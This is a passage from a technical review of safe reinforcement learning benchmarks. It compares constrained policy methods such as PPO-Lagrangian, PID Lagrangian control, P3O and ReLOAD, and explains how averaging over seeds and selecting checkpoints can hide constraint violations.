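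Ray and colleagues call the cost rate a measure of "safety regret", although it does not involve reward. It is closest to weak violation: multiplying it by 1,000 and subtracting 25 gives the weak violation per episode, using observed rather than expected costs. Like any weak score, it can be the same for large oscillations and steady behaviour, as they acknowledge. They still prefer it to a sum of excess costs because it counts every unsafe event, including those within the limit.

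The following results are averages over the 18 tasks, with three runs per task, as a share of PPO's figures.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods add a learned penalty on cost to PPO and to TRPO, a similar algorithm. They ended close to the cost limit but earned at most a third of PPO's return. CPO, which calculates a new penalty at each update, earned much more than the Lagrangian methods but stayed well over the limit. Ray and colleagues rank any learner that breaks the limit below every learner that meets it.

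No column measures regret. The paper plots the return during training, but does not add up the reward lost.

### Benchmarks in current use

*Safety Gymnasium*, a 2023 successor, added tasks with several agents or camera input and a library of 16 algorithms. It remains in use; for example, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses eight of its tasks with five seeds (independent runs with different random numbers). *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes rewards and costs, averaged over the last 50 training episodes, as the standard metrics. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy.

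In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that runs its physics simulation on graphics processors, at 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety Gymnasium, which makes more runs practical. Its eight tasks, which include steering past hazards, walking below a speed limit and reaching for a target with a robot arm, come at three levels of difficulty. They trained PPO and seven safe methods for 500 million steps with ten seeds each, again with a cost limit of 25.

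The table shows final results for five of the methods on two tasks at the easiest level. PPO-PID uses a different rule to set the Lagrange multiplier. P3O raises a penalty weight while the policy is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy.

| Method | Humanoid Velocity: reward | cost | Point Push: reward | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,376 | 1,153 | 64.5 | 227.7 |
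| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,443 | 12.0 | 26.6 | 17.6 |
| PPO-PID | 2,416 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 19.9 |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | 47.7 | 26.7 |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | 64.3 | 24.4 |

An appendix also reports scores for four of the methods during training on the easiest level. Cumulative violation is the average of [V_c(π) − b]₊ over training, divided by b, which makes it the strong violation per episode as a fraction of the limit.

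On Humanoid Velocity, all four methods met the limit at the end, but only FOCOPS also met it throughout training. P3O's final cost of 19.3 does not reflect its costs during training, which exceeded the limit by an average of more than 25 per episode. The 500 million training steps amount to 250,000 full-length episodes on this task, so the total excess cost was more than six million.

P3O also had the highest reward among safe methods in 8 of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method. But among the four methods scored during training, it had the largest violation on all but one of the tasks where violations occurred. P3O might therefore suit someone training in a simulator better than someone training a physical robot.

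The appendix's other score, reward efficiency, is the average return during training divided by the best final return among the compared methods. One minus this score resembles weak regret per episode, but the best observed return may be far below V*, and the score fully counts reward earned while violating the constraint. P3O's violations may therefore partly explain why it averages 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID.

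*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) offers a way to measure true regret. Its tasks are planning problems from operations research, and for the deterministic ones, standard optimisation software can find the highest reward achievable while satisfying all the constraints.

### When a cost of 25.1 counts as unsafe

Tomilin and colleagues count a method as safe on a task only if its final cost is below 25. This is strict feasibility, although the methods mostly aim for a cost of exactly 25. PPO-Lagrangian passes in 96% of the 24 combinations and PPO-PID in 79%. PPO-PID's five failures exceed the limit by at most 1.5, and PPO-Lagrangian's only failure exceeds it by 0.3, so both would pass everywhere under relaxed feasibility with ε = 1.5.

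Random variation between runs can be larger than these differences. In a separate test with 20 seeds, Tomilin and colleagues measured how precisely fewer runs estimate the final reward and cost. The 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the mean with three seeds and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

An algorithm's settings also affect its results. On Point Push, reducing the maximum size of PPO's policy updates raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, higher than the reward FOCOPS achieved.

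### PID control of the price

Stooke and colleagues proposed the rule that PPO-PID uses to reduce oscillation. Let e_k be the amount by which the policy's cost exceeds the limit at update k, negative if it is below. The Lagrange multiplier is then

λ_k = [K_P·e_k + K_I·I_k + K_D·d_k]₊,

where I_k is a running total of the e_k that cannot fall below zero, and d_k is the increase in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the usual Lagrangian method.

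The proportional term lowers the multiplier as soon as the cost starts to fall, without waiting for the running total to shrink. In the two-action case with gradual policy updates and a step size of 0.01, a K_P of 1 shrinks small swings to about a fifth of their size every 1,300-episode cycle. The policy settles at exactly p = 1/2. Unlike the regularised methods, this rule adds no bias, because the proportional term is zero when the cost equals the limit.

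Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on Safety Gym and measured strong violation during training by summing each policy's cost above the limit. Increasing K_I alone reduced the oscillations, but eventually lowered the return because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Adding the proportional term reduced violations while keeping returns high over a wide range of K_I. On one task, adding the derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

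Later comparisons disagree about how much PID control helps:

- In CRAX, PPO-PID violated the limit less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every easiest-level task where either did so, though their final results were similar.
- Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, tested six tasks in the video game Doom with five seeds. PPO-PID met the limits more consistently than PPO-Lagrangian and usually earned more reward.
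- *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after extensive tuning.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID rule with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes how the multiplier is chosen so that it no longer jumps between its lowest and highest values.

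### ReLOAD

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) changes the policy update as well as the multiplier update. Both updates use twice the current gradient minus the previous one, a version of the optimistic gradient method that Ding and colleagues applied to known models. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges when the learner updates its occupancy measure directly and knows the exact values, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

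They also show that an optimistic update on only one side can fail to converge. PID control changes only the multiplier, but it can succeed because it allows stronger damping. An optimistic multiplier update is a special case of the PID rule, with K_P and K_I both equal to the step size. In the two-action case, this gives just enough damping to cancel the outward push from taking finite steps, so the learner keeps circling. The value K_P = 1 used above is a hundred times larger than that step size.

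One ReLOAD experiment uses a two-state version of the two-action case. The ordinary method oscillated, while ReLOAD converged. Averaging the ordinary method's policies also gave a good policy when they were represented as tables, but averaging the parameters of a neural network did not work.

Moskovitz and colleagues found that an existing set of constrained control tasks used extreme limits chosen to avoid oscillation. They therefore assembled five tasks that do cause oscillation and ran eight seeds on each. They scored each method by its final reward minus a penalty for any excess over the limit. ReLOAD scored higher than PID control and the other baselines on all five tasks. In one task, a simulated walker had to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. The walker usually ended up lying down or walking upright above the limit when trained with the ordinary method, while it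 learned to walk on its knees with ReLOAD.

### What averaging hides

On the same walking task, Moskovitz and colleagues show that averaging over seeds makes learning look stable, even though a single run alternates between walking normally and lying on the ground.

The benchmark papers do not work out how averaging affects each score, but it follows from the definitions. If the alternating learner is run ten times in the two-action case, starting with A in five runs and B in the other five, the average reward and average cost across runs are both 1/2 in every episode, which matches the best permitted policy.

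| Score | From the averaged curve | Average of the ten runs' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weak regret and weak violation | 0 | 0 |
| Strong regret and strong violation | 0 | K/4 |
| Final policy | looks optimal | over the limit by 1/2, or short of V* by 1/2 |

Averaging the runs before computing the scores does not change the weak scores, because they are plain sums. It can only lower the strong scores, because runs below the limit offset runs above it. A wide confidence band around the averaged curve is a warning sign, but steady runs that settled at different levels would produce the same band.

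Averaging final costs across runs can hide constraint violations. If five runs end with a cost of 10 and five with a cost of 38, their average is 24, which counts as safe under a limit of 25. Safety Gym avoids this by calculating each run's excess over the limit before averaging.

Averaging over time has a similar effect. HASARD's final results average the last ten data points of each run, so they describe a mixture of late policies rather than the final policy.

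### Choosing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. One can test many checkpoints and keep the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit, instead of using the last policy. This is the repeat-and-test step from online-to-batch conversion. The analysis of its effects below is not from the benchmark papers.

Choosing a checkpoint improves the final score but doesn't change regret or violation during training, so it can make an oscillating learner look good. In the two-action case, about 6% of OptPrimalDual-CMDP's policies are close to optimal, so about 30 of 500 evenly spaced checkpoints would be too, even if the last policy is not.

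Evaluating policies also requires running episodes. Tomilin and colleagues describe their final results as averages over 128 evaluation episodes, though they state in an appendix that the reported figures come from training episodes. Testing each of 500 checkpoints for 128 episodes of 1,000 steps would take 64 million steps, or 13% of the training budget. Step budgets usually cover only training, so they exclude evaluation episodes and any constraint costs incurred in them.

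Even 128 episodes may not be enough to tell whether a policy is safe. *Saute RL* reports that PID control on a driving task had an average cost of 13.7, but one episode in ten cost 48 or more and one in a hundred cost at least 83. That suggests a standard deviation of about 20. If a hundred checkpoints all had a true average cost of 27, about 13 of them would appear to meet a cost limit of 25 in a test of 128 episodes. Choosing the checkpoint with the best test result favours these lucky ones. To correct for this, one can test the chosen policy again on fresh episodes or require a measured cost some way below the limit. Measuring the average cost to within 1 with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 episodes.

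Tuning a method's settings is also a search for a good policy, and it can take far more data than a single training run. In CRAX, the search over PPO-PID's general learning settings covered at least 11 combinations on each of three tasks, with three runs of 300 million steps per combination. That is about 10 billion steps per task, or 20 times as many as in one of the main training runs. If the training were done on a real robot, the violations in all of those runs would count too.
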